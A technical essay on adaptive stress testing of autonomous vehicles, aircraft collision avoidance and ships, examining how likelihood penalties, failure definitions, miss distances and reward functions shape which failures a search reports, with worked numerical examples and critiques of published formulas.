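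The remedy also removes the penalty for waiting. At the crossing, three immediate hesitations have a probability of 7.29·10⁻⁴. If 47 steady steps come first, the probability falls to 5.2·10⁻⁶, because each steady step multiplies it by 0.90. When each step's probability is divided by the peak probability, a steady step contributes a factor of 1 and a hesitation a factor of 0.1, so both paths score 0.001. A tester who prefers early failures then has to add a separate penalty for time.

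There is a fair argument for ignoring length in this way. If every run continued to the horizon after its collision, with the most likely disturbance at each remaining step, all paths would have the same number of steps. Ranking them by density would then give the same order as measuring from the peak.

The argument fails if the spread of the disturbances depends on the state. Suppose changes in wind speed have a standard deviation of 1 m/s in calm weather and 5 m/s in a storm. The peak density is five times as high in calm weather, and subtracting the peak at each step removes that difference along with the units.

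### The crosswalk papers and the Mahalanobis distance

The crosswalk studies use a different substitute for the log density, the *Mahalanobis distance*. For a single quantity, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For a vector $x$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ it is

$$M = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

For a normal distribution, the log density relative to its peak is exactly $-M^2/2$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The papers describe this connection less precisely. Koren and Kochenderfer call the distance a proxy for the likelihood of an action, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says it is related to the log probability.

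Their formulas also differ. The first car study subtracts $\log(1+M)$ at each step. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) subtracts $M$. The crosswalk example in the 2020 statement of the method also subtracts $M$, although Koren and colleagues recommend there that the penalty be proportional to the log probability. Neither formula is half the squared distance.

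All three penalties rise with $M$, so they agree about which of two single disturbances is more likely. They disagree once the search adds them up. Compare one jolt of three standard deviations with three nudges of one standard deviation each:

| Penalty per step | One jolt | Three nudges | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M^2/2$ (normal distribution) | 4.5 | 1.5 | Nudges |
| $M$ | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| $\log(1+M)$ | 1.39 | 2.08 | Jolt |

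The first car study's stated model is a normal distribution, under which a series of small deviations is far more likely than a single large one. Its penalty, however, favours the single large deviation. The study's "most likely" collision may therefore include a sudden lunge that is much less likely under the pedestrian model than a gradual drift.

That study also shows a problem that the correct formula would not solve. In the first of its three crosswalk arrangements, the tree search's best collision scored −131 and the neural network's scored −62. The researchers attributed much of the gap to sensor noise that the tree search could not remove. Its path scored −71 when they rescored it as if the noise were zero. They conclude that noise in a good solution should be very sparse.

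In a most likely failure path, the sensors are perfect and the pedestrian never wavers except where the collision requires it. This follows from the objective, but real sensors are noisy all the time. With six normally distributed numbers per step, the average value of $M^2/2$ is 3, so an ordinary, uneventful run of 100 steps scores about −300 relative to the peak. A most likely failure path can score far higher because it leaves out most of this noise. Such a path is better read as the smallest departure from average behaviour that causes a failure than as a picture of how the failure would look on the road.

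### Reading the aircraft densities

Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each aircraft failure they illustrate, and say it can serve as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. In one failure, two aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting to his first instruction, and the density is 5.3·10⁻¹⁸. In another, one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards an aircraft in level flight, and the density is 2.7·10⁻⁴.

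Each density is a product with one factor per simulated second, so it can be small without any single step being extraordinary. The first failure comes after 36 seconds, and 36 factors of about 0.33 would give its density of 5.3·10⁻¹⁸. The other comes after 45 seconds, and 45 factors of about 0.83 would give its density of 2.7·10⁻⁴. If these densities were probabilities, the first failure would happen once in about 190 quadrillion such encounters, and the other would be 50 trillion times as likely.

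The numbers also depend on units. If a climb rate enters the density at each of the 36 steps, recording it in feet per second instead of feet per minute would multiply the result by 60³⁶, or about 10⁶⁴. The two failures are hard to compare in any units, because they differ in length and starting state. They also come from different kinds of search, since the one that found the turning climb looked for cases in which ACAS X fails and its predecessor does not.

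Lipkis and Agogino conclude that the density of a failure path is not meaningful in either absolute or relative terms, and that readers can easily mistake it for evidence of exceptionally low risk. Their claim about relative terms is slightly too strong. For two paths with the same start and the same number of steps, the ratio of the densities shows which small neighbourhood of disturbances is more probable. Their main reason is that the density at one point does not measure how wide a range of disturbances around it causes the failure, and this is correct. Suppose one failure has a density of 4 but occurs only if an acceleration falls in a band 0.01 wide, and another has a density of 1 across a band 0.2 wide. Their probabilities are about 0.04 and 0.2, so a search for the highest density reports the first failure even though it is five times less likely.

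The aircraft researchers call the turning climb operationally very rare, although its density is the highest that they report. They also found failures in which two aircraft are about to pass safely at different altitudes and one suddenly accelerates towards the other. They say these failures are even rarer than their model predicts. The real system warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, so they are less likely to blunder into another aircraft's path, but the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. The search could not have found this error because it takes every probability from the model, so finding it took people who knew how pilots fly.

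### A penalty on abrupt turns

Sitorus and colleagues define the goal of their 2026 ship study as finding the most likely failure, but the reward they give the learner contains no model of how ships behave. At each waypoint, the learner chooses an angle by which a ship turns, and the reward includes a penalty for the difference between this angle and the previous one.

The penalty looks like a likelihood. It starts from the log density of a truncated normal distribution centred on zero, subtracts the value at the peak, and divides by the full range, so that the result runs from 0 for no change to −1 for the largest change allowed. However, the standard deviation appears in both the top and the bottom of this fraction and cancels out. What remains is

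$$-\left(\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the angle and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest change allowed. Half the maximum change always costs a quarter of the maximum penalty, whether real ships make such changes hourly or never. Radar or tracking data could not improve this term, because it has no parameter for them to set.

The penalty also has some odd consequences. The study's formula measures each angle from the leg the ship is already on. A ship that sails in a curve by turning 20° at every waypoint incurs no penalty after the first turn, while one that turns 20° once and then sails straight is penalized twice, once for starting to turn and once for stopping. The weight of the penalty grows as a ship uses up its waypoints, so abrupt changes are penalized least early on.

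A separate term rewards a ship for steering towards an interception with the ship under test. This speeds up the search but doesn't reflect likelihood, since ordinary ships try not to collide. In this study, then, a "most likely" failure is a collision that the other ships reach by fairly smooth courses, with a bonus for steering towards the ship under test. The researchers wanted smooth courses because they are more believable than jerky ones, but an engineer can't use the score to judge whether one collision is more likely than another at sea.

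### Does the most likely failure bound the others?

Koren and colleagues draw an upper bound from the most likely failure, but it applies to each path separately, so the total probability of a collision can exceed it. The crossing is small enough to show by how much, and the table lists every path that ends in a collision within three steps.

| Disturbances | Possible orders | Probability of each | Total |
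|---|---|---|---|
| Three hesitations | 1 | 7.29·10⁻⁴ | 7.29·10⁻⁴ |
| Two hesitations and a dart | 3 | 8.1·10⁻⁵ | 2.43·10⁻⁴ |
| Two darts and a steady step | 2 | 9.0·10⁻⁵ | 1.80·10⁻⁴ |
| Two darts in a row at the start | 1 | 1.0·10⁻⁴ | 1.00·10⁻⁴ |
| A hesitation and two darts | 2 | 9.0·10⁻⁶ | 0.18·10⁻⁴ |
| All failure paths | 9 | | 1.27·10⁻³ |

Three hesitations is at least as likely as any of the other eight paths, but the total probability of failure is 1.27·10⁻³, which is 1.7 times the bound.

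The gap widens quickly as runs get longer. With the example wrapper's horizon of 50 steps, the most likely failure path is still three immediate hesitations, with a probability of 7.29·10⁻⁴. But the probability of a collision within those 50 steps is about 89%, because there are many ways to fit a few hesitations and darts into them. For continuous disturbances, the bound is even less informative, because every individual path has a probability of zero.

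The bound also assumes that the search has found the true maximum. Koren and colleagues note that AST can converge on a local solution. In the first car study, the tree search missed the maximum, since the neural network found a collision with a much higher score in the same arrangement. When the disturbances are discrete, though, any failure path that a search finds gives a firm lower bound on the probability of failure, because under the disturbance model the system must fail at least as often as that path occurs.

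A tester needs to add up the paths around a failure path to get the probability of failure. Lipkis and Agogino do this by importance sampling. At each step they draw the disturbance either from the original model or from a copy of it shifted onto the failure path that AST found, which makes failures common. Each failing run counts with a weight of $p/q$, where $p$ is its density under the original model and $q$ is its density under the mixture of the two models. The units cancel in this ratio, so the average weight is a probability. This estimate tends to be too low, because the samples can cluster in one kind of failure and miss the rest. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees on how far such an estimate can be from the true failure probability after a finite number of samples.

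Other researchers try to reproduce the whole range of failures, as in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce sensor errors that lead to collisions, and judges it partly by its failure rate (the share of generated runs that end in a collision) and its coverage (how much of the true variety of failures those runs include). A generator that replayed only the most likely failure path would have a perfect failure rate but very little coverage.

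## How does the wrapper decide that a failure has happened?

The event indicator is the result of a test that the tester writes, usually as a condition on the simulator's state. For two aircraft with a horizontal separation of $h$ feet and a vertical separation of $v$ feet, a near mid-air collision is

$$h < 500 \quad \text{and} \quad v < 100.$$

The event set is a cylinder around each aircraft, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet tall. The wrapper counts a failure when another plane enters the cylinder, even if the two planes don't touch.

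The *cart-pole*, a standard test problem in control, has a different kind of condition. A cart slides along a track and has to keep a hinged pole upright. Koren and colleagues describe a stress test of a neural network that pushes the cart, in which the disturbance is an extra sideways force. The event is

$$|x| > x_{\max} \quad \text{or} \quad |\theta| > \theta_{\max},$$

where $x$ is the cart's distance from its starting point and $\theta$ is the pole's angle. Either condition is enough.

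Writing "or" instead of "and" in a failure condition can make a search count harmless events as failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* describes an experiment in which two cars approach a crosswalk with a pedestrian on either side. As worded, the paper's failure condition is met whenever the lengthwise *or* sideways distance between the lead car and a pedestrian is below 0.5 metres. At the stated starting speeds, a car that never brakes passes the pedestrians while they are still 2.1 metres to the side. The lengthwise distance is then zero, so a search that used the condition as written would count this harmless pass as a failure. The researchers presumably meant "and".

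### The ferry that stood still

A definition of failure can be coded correctly and still be too loose. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel tested an earlier version of the navigation software of milliAmpere 2, a small ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, in 2022. The software keeps the ferry on a fixed route and avoids collisions only by varying its speed within a range of −0.2 to 1.2 metres per second. The learner steers one or two other vessels and adds noise to the ferry's estimates of those vessels' positions.

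The researchers first defined a failure as any collision, meaning that the ferry enters a diamond-shaped region around another vessel. The region extends 32.5 metres ahead of the vessel and 22.5 metres in the other directions. The simulator treats the ferry as a point, so the region has to include the ferry's own dimensions, along with 10 metres for the other vessel and some safety margin. Some of the events counted as collisions could therefore be close passes.

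In most of the failures that the search found, another vessel ran into the stationary ferry. The researchers did not regard these as failures of the collision avoidance system, since stopping is one of the few things the ferry can do when another vessel approaches. They changed the definition of failure so that a collision counts only if the ferry is moving.

The failures they then describe are more informative. In one, a vessel heading almost due west turns almost due south, towards the ferry, and hits it bow-on seven seconds later. The vessel is moving at 4.59 metres per second and the ferry at 0.73. In another, the ferry is caught between two vessels and tries to pass behind one, which turns sharply and blocks it. The researchers still had to pick out the realistic cases by hand, and admit the other vessels often behave irrationally.

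Movement is only a rough sign of fault. The ferry can't outrun a vessel going almost four times the ferry's top speed, so a collision may be unavoidable even when the ferry is moving. The new definition also excludes stopping in the path of traffic, which is a mistake the software could really make.

### Failures for which the car is at fault

The reward-augmentation study included fault in its definition of failure because AST tends to report unavoidable collisions, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. To exclude these, the study used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

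RSS calculates a minimum safe distance lengthwise and another sideways. The study assumes no reaction delay, and for two road users moving in the same direction the lengthwise distance is then

$$d = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{v_1^2}{2a_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2a_{\max}}\right),$$

where $v_1$ is the speed of the one behind, $v_2$ is the speed of the one in front, $a_{\min}$ is the braking that the rules demand and $a_{\max}$ is the hardest braking possible. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle has no lengthwise speed, so with the study's braking value of 0.7 g, a car at 11.2 metres per second needs about 9 metres. The situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. If the lengthwise distance was the last to become too short, the car has to brake at 0.7 g or more, and any weaker response is improper.

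Let $f_{\text{imp}}$ be the fraction of a path's time steps at which the car behaves improperly. Under the new definition, a collision counts as a failure only if $f_{\text{imp}}$ is above a threshold, which the tester sets to at least 0 and less than 1.

The new event set contains whole paths instead of the original's states, so the same collision can count as a failure on one path and not on another. The wrapper therefore has to tally improper steps during the run. The fraction of improper steps also depends on the length of the run. Ten improper steps are 25% of a 40-step run but only 10% of a 100-step run, so a long, uneventful approach can bring the fraction below the threshold even if the car drove badly.

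To compare the definitions, the researchers trained one learner with each and sampled 1,000 disturbance sequences per learner. With the original definition, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new one, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

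The study also replaces the miss distance with $f_{\text{imp}}$, on the grounds that improper driving makes a collision more likely. But the published formula subtracts $\beta f_{\text{imp}}$ from the reward, where $\beta$ is a weight set to 1,000 in the paper's original reward. If $\beta$ is positive, worse driving by the car lowers the learner's score, the opposite of what the researchers intended. Subtracting $\beta(1 - f_{\text{imp}})$ would match their explanation.

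### Failures that differ from one another

A search can also return the same failure many times. The same study therefore adds a reward for failures unlike those already found. It divides each path into $n$ segments, takes the average position $c^i$ within each segment, and defines the dissimilarity of two paths as

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert.$$

A path that ends in a failure normally earns 0 at its last step. Under the new reward, it earns $\gamma$ times its average dissimilarity from the best failures found so far, where $\gamma$ is a weight that the tester sets. The researchers tried this reward on the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, using a tree search to look for 25 failures each time.

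| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, all 25 failures were variations of the same event, in which a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had stopped well before the crosswalk. With the new reward, ten of the 25 pointed to possible faults in the driving software.

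Including $D$ in the score means that the highest-scoring failure may not be the most likely one. A path's score also changes as the search finds other failures, so the learner's objective keeps changing. And because $D$ compares only where people and cars went, it can treat two failures with the same cause as very different. For example, the car might brake too late both for pedestrians from the left and for pedestrians from the right.

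### Measuring a near miss

Early in a search, nearly every run ends without a failure, and the event indicator is "false" for all of those runs. The learner can use the miss distance to see which of them came closer to failing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) gives some evidence that near misses are worth following up. Its tool, Foresee, forecasts where a simulated car could go next, uses the forecasts to identify near misses, and tries small variations on each. Foresee exposed 128.7% more failures than a random approach and 38.1% more than an existing failure predictor.

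A useful miss distance gets steadily smaller as runs approach the event. Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point and argue that it has this property. This is only roughly true, because the points at a given distance form a sphere, while the event set is a flat cylinder. A score that fits the cylinder is the larger of $h/500$ and $v/100$, where $h$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. This score is below 1 exactly when the event has occurred.

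| Horizontal (ft) | Vertical (ft) | Event | Straight-line distance (ft) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 90 | true | 498 | 0.98 |
| 501 | 0 | false | 501 | 1.002 |
| 0 | 150 | false | 150 | 1.5 |

The last encounter is by far the closest in straight-line distance, although the second is only a foot from being an event. This mismatch can direct the search towards the wrong near misses, but it can't make a near miss score higher than a failure, because the reward doesn't use the miss distance when the event has occurred.

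It also matters when the distance is measured. The crosswalk studies use the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run. A car that starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second and never brakes is 21 metres past the crosswalk after five seconds. The final distance is then much the same whether the car missed the pedestrian by a few centimetres or by several metres. Using the smallest distance during the run avoids this, but the wrapper has to keep track of it.

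When there are several obstacles, the wrapper has to combine their distances. Vatle and colleagues take the average. Suppose one vessel passes 10 metres from a collision while another stays 200 metres away. The average is 105 metres, so this run scores lower than one in which both vessels stay 100 metres away, even though it came closer to a collision. Sitorus and colleagues also average over ships, but they first convert each distance beyond the collision threshold into a penalty of $-\log(1 + \text{distance})$. The near miss then scores −3.85, which is correctly higher than the other run's −4.62.

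The simplest alternative is to use only the nearest vessel, which fits a definition of failure as hitting at least one vessel. However, this does not reward the learner for moving a second vessel into position, and the ferry failure with two vessels depended on both.

Miss distance is also misleading when a simulation passes through safer states on the way to a failure. In tests of ACAS X's predecessor, Lee and colleagues found an encounter in which two aircraft cross paths safely and the system withdraws its instructions. The aircraft keep turning towards each other and have a near mid-air collision when they cross again. If the score is based on the closest approach, the learner gets no credit for setting up the second crossing until the aircraft are closer than they were at the first.

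Sometimes there is no good measure of how close a run is to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* points out that, until the run ends, the learner is then rewarded only for choosing likely disturbances, which favours ordinary behaviour. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so these rewards may lead the learner away from failures.

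### Scores from temporal logic

A tester can also derive the miss distance from a formal statement of the safety rule. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes *signal temporal logic* as a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. It has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and each rule has a robustness score, which falsifiers try to push below zero.

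In the standard definition, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. The rule that two aircraft must always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically therefore has the robustness

$$\min_t \, \max(h_t - 500,\; v_t - 100).$$

This measure follows the shape of the event set. The encounter with a horizontal separation of 501 feet scores 1, and the one with a vertical separation of 150 feet scores 50.

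A robustness score can encourage the learner to ram a stationary ferry even when the tester has defined failure to exclude this. Suppose the rule is that the ferry must always be outside every collision region or stationary. Let $d_t$ be its distance in metres from the nearest region, negative inside, and $u_t$ its speed in metres per second. The robustness is the lowest value over time of $\max(d_t, -u_t)$. If a vessel rams the stationary ferry and the ferry ends up 5 metres inside the region, the score is $\max(-5, 0) = 0$. If a vessel misses the moving ferry by 1 metre, the score is 1. The ramming doesn't count as a failure, but it gets the lowest score possible without one, so a learner rewarded for low scores may go back to ramming.

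A tester could require a minimum speed and give speed more weight relative to distance, but choosing the weight takes the same kind of judgement as designing a miss distance by hand. The minimum and maximum operations also make the score depend on a single moment of the run, so many changes to the disturbances have no effect on it until a different moment becomes the worst. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say that falsification tools often use derivative-free search methods because of these operations and the complexity of the simulators.

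### Collisions between two checks

The wrapper tests the state only at separate moments, so a collision that starts and ends between two checks leaves the flag at "false". Suppose two objects move through the event set along a line of length $L$ at relative speed $w$, and the wrapper checks every $\Delta t$ seconds. If $L$ is shorter than $w\,\Delta t$ and the timing is random, the chance of missing the event is

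$$1 - \frac{L}{w\,\Delta t}.$$

If a collision means that a car is within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian both lengthwise and sideways, the car meets that definition for 1 metre of travel. At 11.1 metres per second, it covers that metre in about 0.09 seconds, so a wrapper that checks every 0.1 seconds misses about 10% of such collisions, and one that checks every second misses about 91%.

A wrapper that checks for failure at every integration step can still miss one if the steps are long. The aircraft simulator advances in one-second steps. Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at about 1,520 feet per second, so they cross the 1,000-foot cylinder in 0.66 seconds. A wrapper that tested only the simulated states would miss about a third of these encounters.

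The remedy is to calculate what happened between the states. If the relative position is $r$ and the relative velocity $\nu$ is constant during the step, the closest approach comes at

$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot \nu}{\nu \cdot \nu},$$

limited to the length of the step, and the distance at that time is $\lVert r + \nu t^* \rVert$. The ship software tested by Sitorus and colleagues uses the same formula to predict close encounters. For the cylinder, the wrapper has to work out when the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and when they are within 100 feet vertically, and then check whether those periods overlap.

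Missed events also bias the search. Fast collisions spend the least time in the event set, so the wrapper misses them most often and penalises the learner for runs that did find a collision. Over many runs, this pushes the learner towards slow collisions. The simulation also continues after a missed collision, and may later report a failure that could not have followed it.

### Failures caused by the simulator

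Even when the wrapper correctly flags a failure, that failure might not happen outside the simulator. Repeating the run in another simulator is one way to detect this. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. In one example, a car drives the same 70-metre, three-curve road in each simulator. It stays in its lane in one and leaves it in the other two.

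In the MultiSim study, a failure is valid if it occurs in all the simulators. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were valid. MultiSim runs every scenario in more than one simulator during the search and favours those on which the simulators agree, which raised the figure to 70%. Simulators can still agree on a false failure if they share the same error, such as the missing effect of traffic warnings in the aircraft study, and a failure that appears in only one may be real if the others leave out the physics behind it.

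Running everything in several detailed simulators takes a lot of computing time. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, combine a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. The simple simulator can report a failure that the detailed one doesn't confirm, which wastes time, or miss one that the detailed one would find, which is worse. SimFusion therefore trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on a scenario, and uses the simple simulator only when the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence. In tests with two driving systems, SimFusion ran the detailed simulator 31% less often than a search that used only that simulator, and found on average 2.1 times as many failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. SimFusion treats the detailed simulator's results as correct, so any errors in that simulator remain.

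A single simulator may also produce different outcomes from identical inputs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes this in a simulated mobile robot, where the possible causes include floating-point arithmetic, the order in which events are processed, communication delays, and variation in how long the robot's neural network takes to respond. In the paper's other case, an elevator system, the simulation is deterministic but the system under test is not, because it assigns elevators with a randomised search.

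False failures are a serious problem for AST because the search keeps its best results. If a timing glitch causes a false failure in 1% of runs, a search of 2,000 runs will find about 20 of them, and may well report one as its main result. Testers should replay every reported failure several times with the same disturbances and record how often it recurs.

### Wanted and unwanted endings

IsTerminal alone doesn't show whether a run ended in a failure or at the horizon, so the reward has to combine it with the event indicator. Lee and colleagues apply the miss-distance penalty when the run has ended *and* no failure has occurred. One of the reward formulas published by Vatle and colleagues has "or" instead of "and". Under that formula, every ordinary step would receive the penalty, and no step would earn a reward for likelihood. This is probably a misprint, but code that copied it would run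 without an error message.

With a narrower definition of failure, the wrapper needs another way to end a run, because some collisions, such as a vessel ramming the stationary ferry, no longer count. Vatle and colleagues state that a run ends only at a failure or at the maximum number of steps, so this collision would not end it. If the ferry then started to move while still inside the other vessel's region, the flag would become "true", and the ramming would count as a failure after all. The wrapper should end such a run at the first contact and report that no failure occurred.

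Two flags are still too few if there are several wanted events. In the ship study, a run succeeds and earns the same reward whether the ship under test hits another ship or stays too far from its planned route for too long. The results tables list only collisions with the ship under test, collisions between the other ships, and "no collision". A run that succeeded by forcing the ship off its route would presumably be counted under "no collision", along with the runs in which the search failed. The wrapper can prevent this by also returning the reason each run ended.

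## How do these outputs become a reward?

After each step, the wrapper returns a likelihood, an event flag and a miss distance, and IsTerminal returns whether the run has ended. A reinforcement learner must receive a single number per step, so a *reward function* has to combine these four outputs. It also has to express the constraint that the run must end in the event, because a standard learner maximises a sum of rewards and can't take constraints separately.

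### The three cases

Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without one} \\ \log \rho & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the transition likelihood, $d$ is the miss distance and $R_E$ is a fixed bonus of 0 or more. A run collects $\log \rho$ at each ordinary step and then one final reward, either $R_E$ or $-d$. Moss and colleagues say that the bonus is generally 0. If the tester has no usable miss distance, $-d$ can be a large negative constant.

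The bonus is the same for every failure, so a collision between two aircraft earns no more than a pass just inside the 500-foot limit. Once the learner can reach a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

### From a sum to a product

For a run with disturbances $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$, the return is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + B = \log \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) + B,$$

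where $B$ is the final reward. The product is the path likelihood that AST is meant to maximise. The logarithm of a number rises whenever the number does, and all failures have the same $B$, so the failure with the highest return is the most likely failure path.

This works only if the learner adds up the rewards without discounting. Many reinforcement learners multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, as do Sitorus and colleagues in the 2026 ship study. In the first car study, however, Koren and colleagues trained their neural network with a discount factor of 0.99. This reduces the penalty for a disturbance to 61% of its full value at step 50 and to 37% at step 100. A pedestrian who keeps her speed and direction incurs no penalty in that study, so the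 learner can reduce the total penalty for the same deviations by postponing them.

Lee and colleagues add one more line to their derivation, replacing the sum of logarithms with the product, citing the convexity of the logarithm, and leaving $R_E$ and $-d$ unchanged. The two expressions are not equal, and different paths can maximize them. Suppose the crossing has a horizon of three steps, $R_E$ is 0, and the penalty for a pedestrian who keeps pace throughout is the miss distance of 6. With the product, keeping pace scores 0.729 − 6 = −5.27 and three hesitations, which end in a collision, score 0.000729, so the collision scores higher. With the sum of logarithms, which is what the learner receives, keeping pace scores −6.32 and three hesitations score −7.22, so the learner gets a higher reward for avoiding the collision.

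If the return were a product of probabilities, a penalty of 1 for missing would always be enough, because the product can't exceed 1. The real return has no such limit, so the penalty has to be larger when failures are less likely.

### How large the gap has to be

The paper does say that the learner will put failures first if the difference between $R_E$ and $-d$ is sufficiently large. Let $P_F$ be the likelihood of the most likely failure path. That path has the highest return of all if every run without a failure satisfies

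$$R_E + d > \log \frac{P_N}{P_F},$$

where $P_N$ is the likelihood of that run and $d$ is its miss distance. At the crossing, keeping pace for three steps is 1,000 times as likely as hesitating three times. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, but the gap between the two endings is only 6.

The table gives the returns of several three-step paths, first with the raw miss distance as the penalty and then with ten times that distance.

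| Disturbances | Log likelihood | Miss distance | Return, raw penalty | Return, penalty × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steady steps | −0.32 | 6 | −6.32 | −60.3 |
| One hesitation, two steady steps | −2.62 | 4 | −6.62 | −42.6 |
| Two hesitations, one steady step | −4.92 | 2 | −6.92 | −24.9 |
| A hesitation, a dart and a steady step | −7.12 | 1 | −8.12 | −17.1 |
| Three hesitations | −7.22 | Collision | −7.22 | −7.22 |
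| Two darts in a row | −9.21 | Collision | −9.21 | −9.21 |
| A hesitation and two darts | −11.62 | Collision | −11.62 | −11.62 |

With the unscaled miss-distance penalty, replacing a steady step with a hesitation lowers the return by 0.30, because the likelihood term falls by 2.30 and the penalty shrinks by only 2. A learner that improves its path one disturbance at a time therefore moves away from the collision. With the penalty multiplied by 10, the lowest-scoring failure gets −11.62 and the highest-scoring run without a failure gets −17.1, so every failure ranks above every run without one.

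A smaller multiplier would also have worked. Any value above 1.15 ranks three hesitations first, and any above 4.5 ranks all the failures above the near misses. It is worth exceeding 4.5 because a learner usually finds an unlikely failure before a likely one. If near misses score higher than that first failure, the learner may abandon it instead of improving it.

The horizon also affects the comparison. Each steady step lowers the score by 0.11, so over 12 or more steps, a steady pace scores lower than three immediate hesitations, even with the raw penalty. A tester who tuned the reward on long runs could find that it fails on short ones. If the wrapper measures likelihoods relative to the peak, steady steps don't lower the score, and the raw penalty is too small at every horizon.

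Changing the units can also break the condition. The least likely of the aircraft failures described earlier has a density of 5.3·10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is about −40. Aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are at least 100 feet apart, so the penalty for a miss is at least 100 if distances are in feet, but could be as small as 0.016 if they are in nautical miles. In the flight-plan study, Moss and colleagues multiplied their miss distance by 100 to bring it into the range of the log-likelihoods.

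Vatle and colleagues instead widened the gap by setting the failure bonus, $R_E$, high enough to outweigh the "maximum cumulative unlikeliness" of a run. Such a maximum exists for the other vessels' speeds and headings, which have upper and lower limits in their model, but not for the noise in the ferry's tracking system, which is normally distributed and can in principle take any value. No finite bonus can therefore rank every conceivable failure above the runs that don't fail, though one can still be high enough for the failures that a search is likely to meet.

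### Constants and heuristics

In their 2020 statement of the method, Koren and colleagues use the same three cases with more adjustable parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a failure has occurred} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s) & \text{if the run reached the horizon without one} \\ -g(a) - \eta h(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a large constant, $f(s)$ is an optional measure such as the miss distance, $g(a)$ scores the disturbance $a$, and $h(s)$ is optional guidance given at every step. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\eta$ weight the two optional terms.

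The constant matters most when the miss distance shrinks to zero at the edge of the event set. A run that misses by a centimetre then receives almost no penalty and may be slightly likelier than the nearest failure, so the learner could settle on near misses. Adding $\alpha$ keeps a gap between the rewards for a near miss and a failure. The ship study has no such constant. Its distance penalty shrinks to 0 at the collision threshold, and its reward for a failure is also 0, so the gap disappears. This may do little harm in practice, because the penalty uses the distance at the end of the run, when the ships have often moved apart.

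The published penalties are large. In the first car study, Koren and colleagues penalized a run without a collision by 10,000, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Later crosswalk studies used penalties ten times as large. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, the weight on distance is 0 in the two harder scenarios, so all runs without a collision get the same final penalty.

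For the aircraft example, Koren and colleagues list $\alpha$ as infinite. That satisfies the gap condition exactly, but a learner that averages returns can't use it, because a single run without a failure makes the average minus infinity.

Even a finite penalty can outweigh the likelihood. The best collisions that the tree search and the neural network found in the first crosswalk arrangement differed by 69 points. A policy that draws its disturbances at random, as the neural network does, sometimes misses its target collision. If it misses in 1% of runs, it loses at least 100 points on average, which is more than the difference between those two collisions. Such a policy can score higher with an unlikely collision that it reaches every time than with a likelier one that it sometimes misses.

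A tree search that records its best single run, as the aircraft search did, is less exposed to this problem. The averages still influence which paths it explores, but they don't determine which one it reports.

### Signs and misprints

The signs in the 2020 formula can't all be right as printed. Koren and colleagues recommend that $g(a)$ be proportional to $\log P(a)$, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. That logarithm is never positive, so $-g(a)$ is never negative and is largest for the least likely disturbance. At the crossing, a dart would earn 4.61 and a steady step 0.11. The paper's cart-pole and aircraft examples have this problem, but its crosswalk example doesn't, because there $g(a)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which grows as a disturbance becomes less likely.

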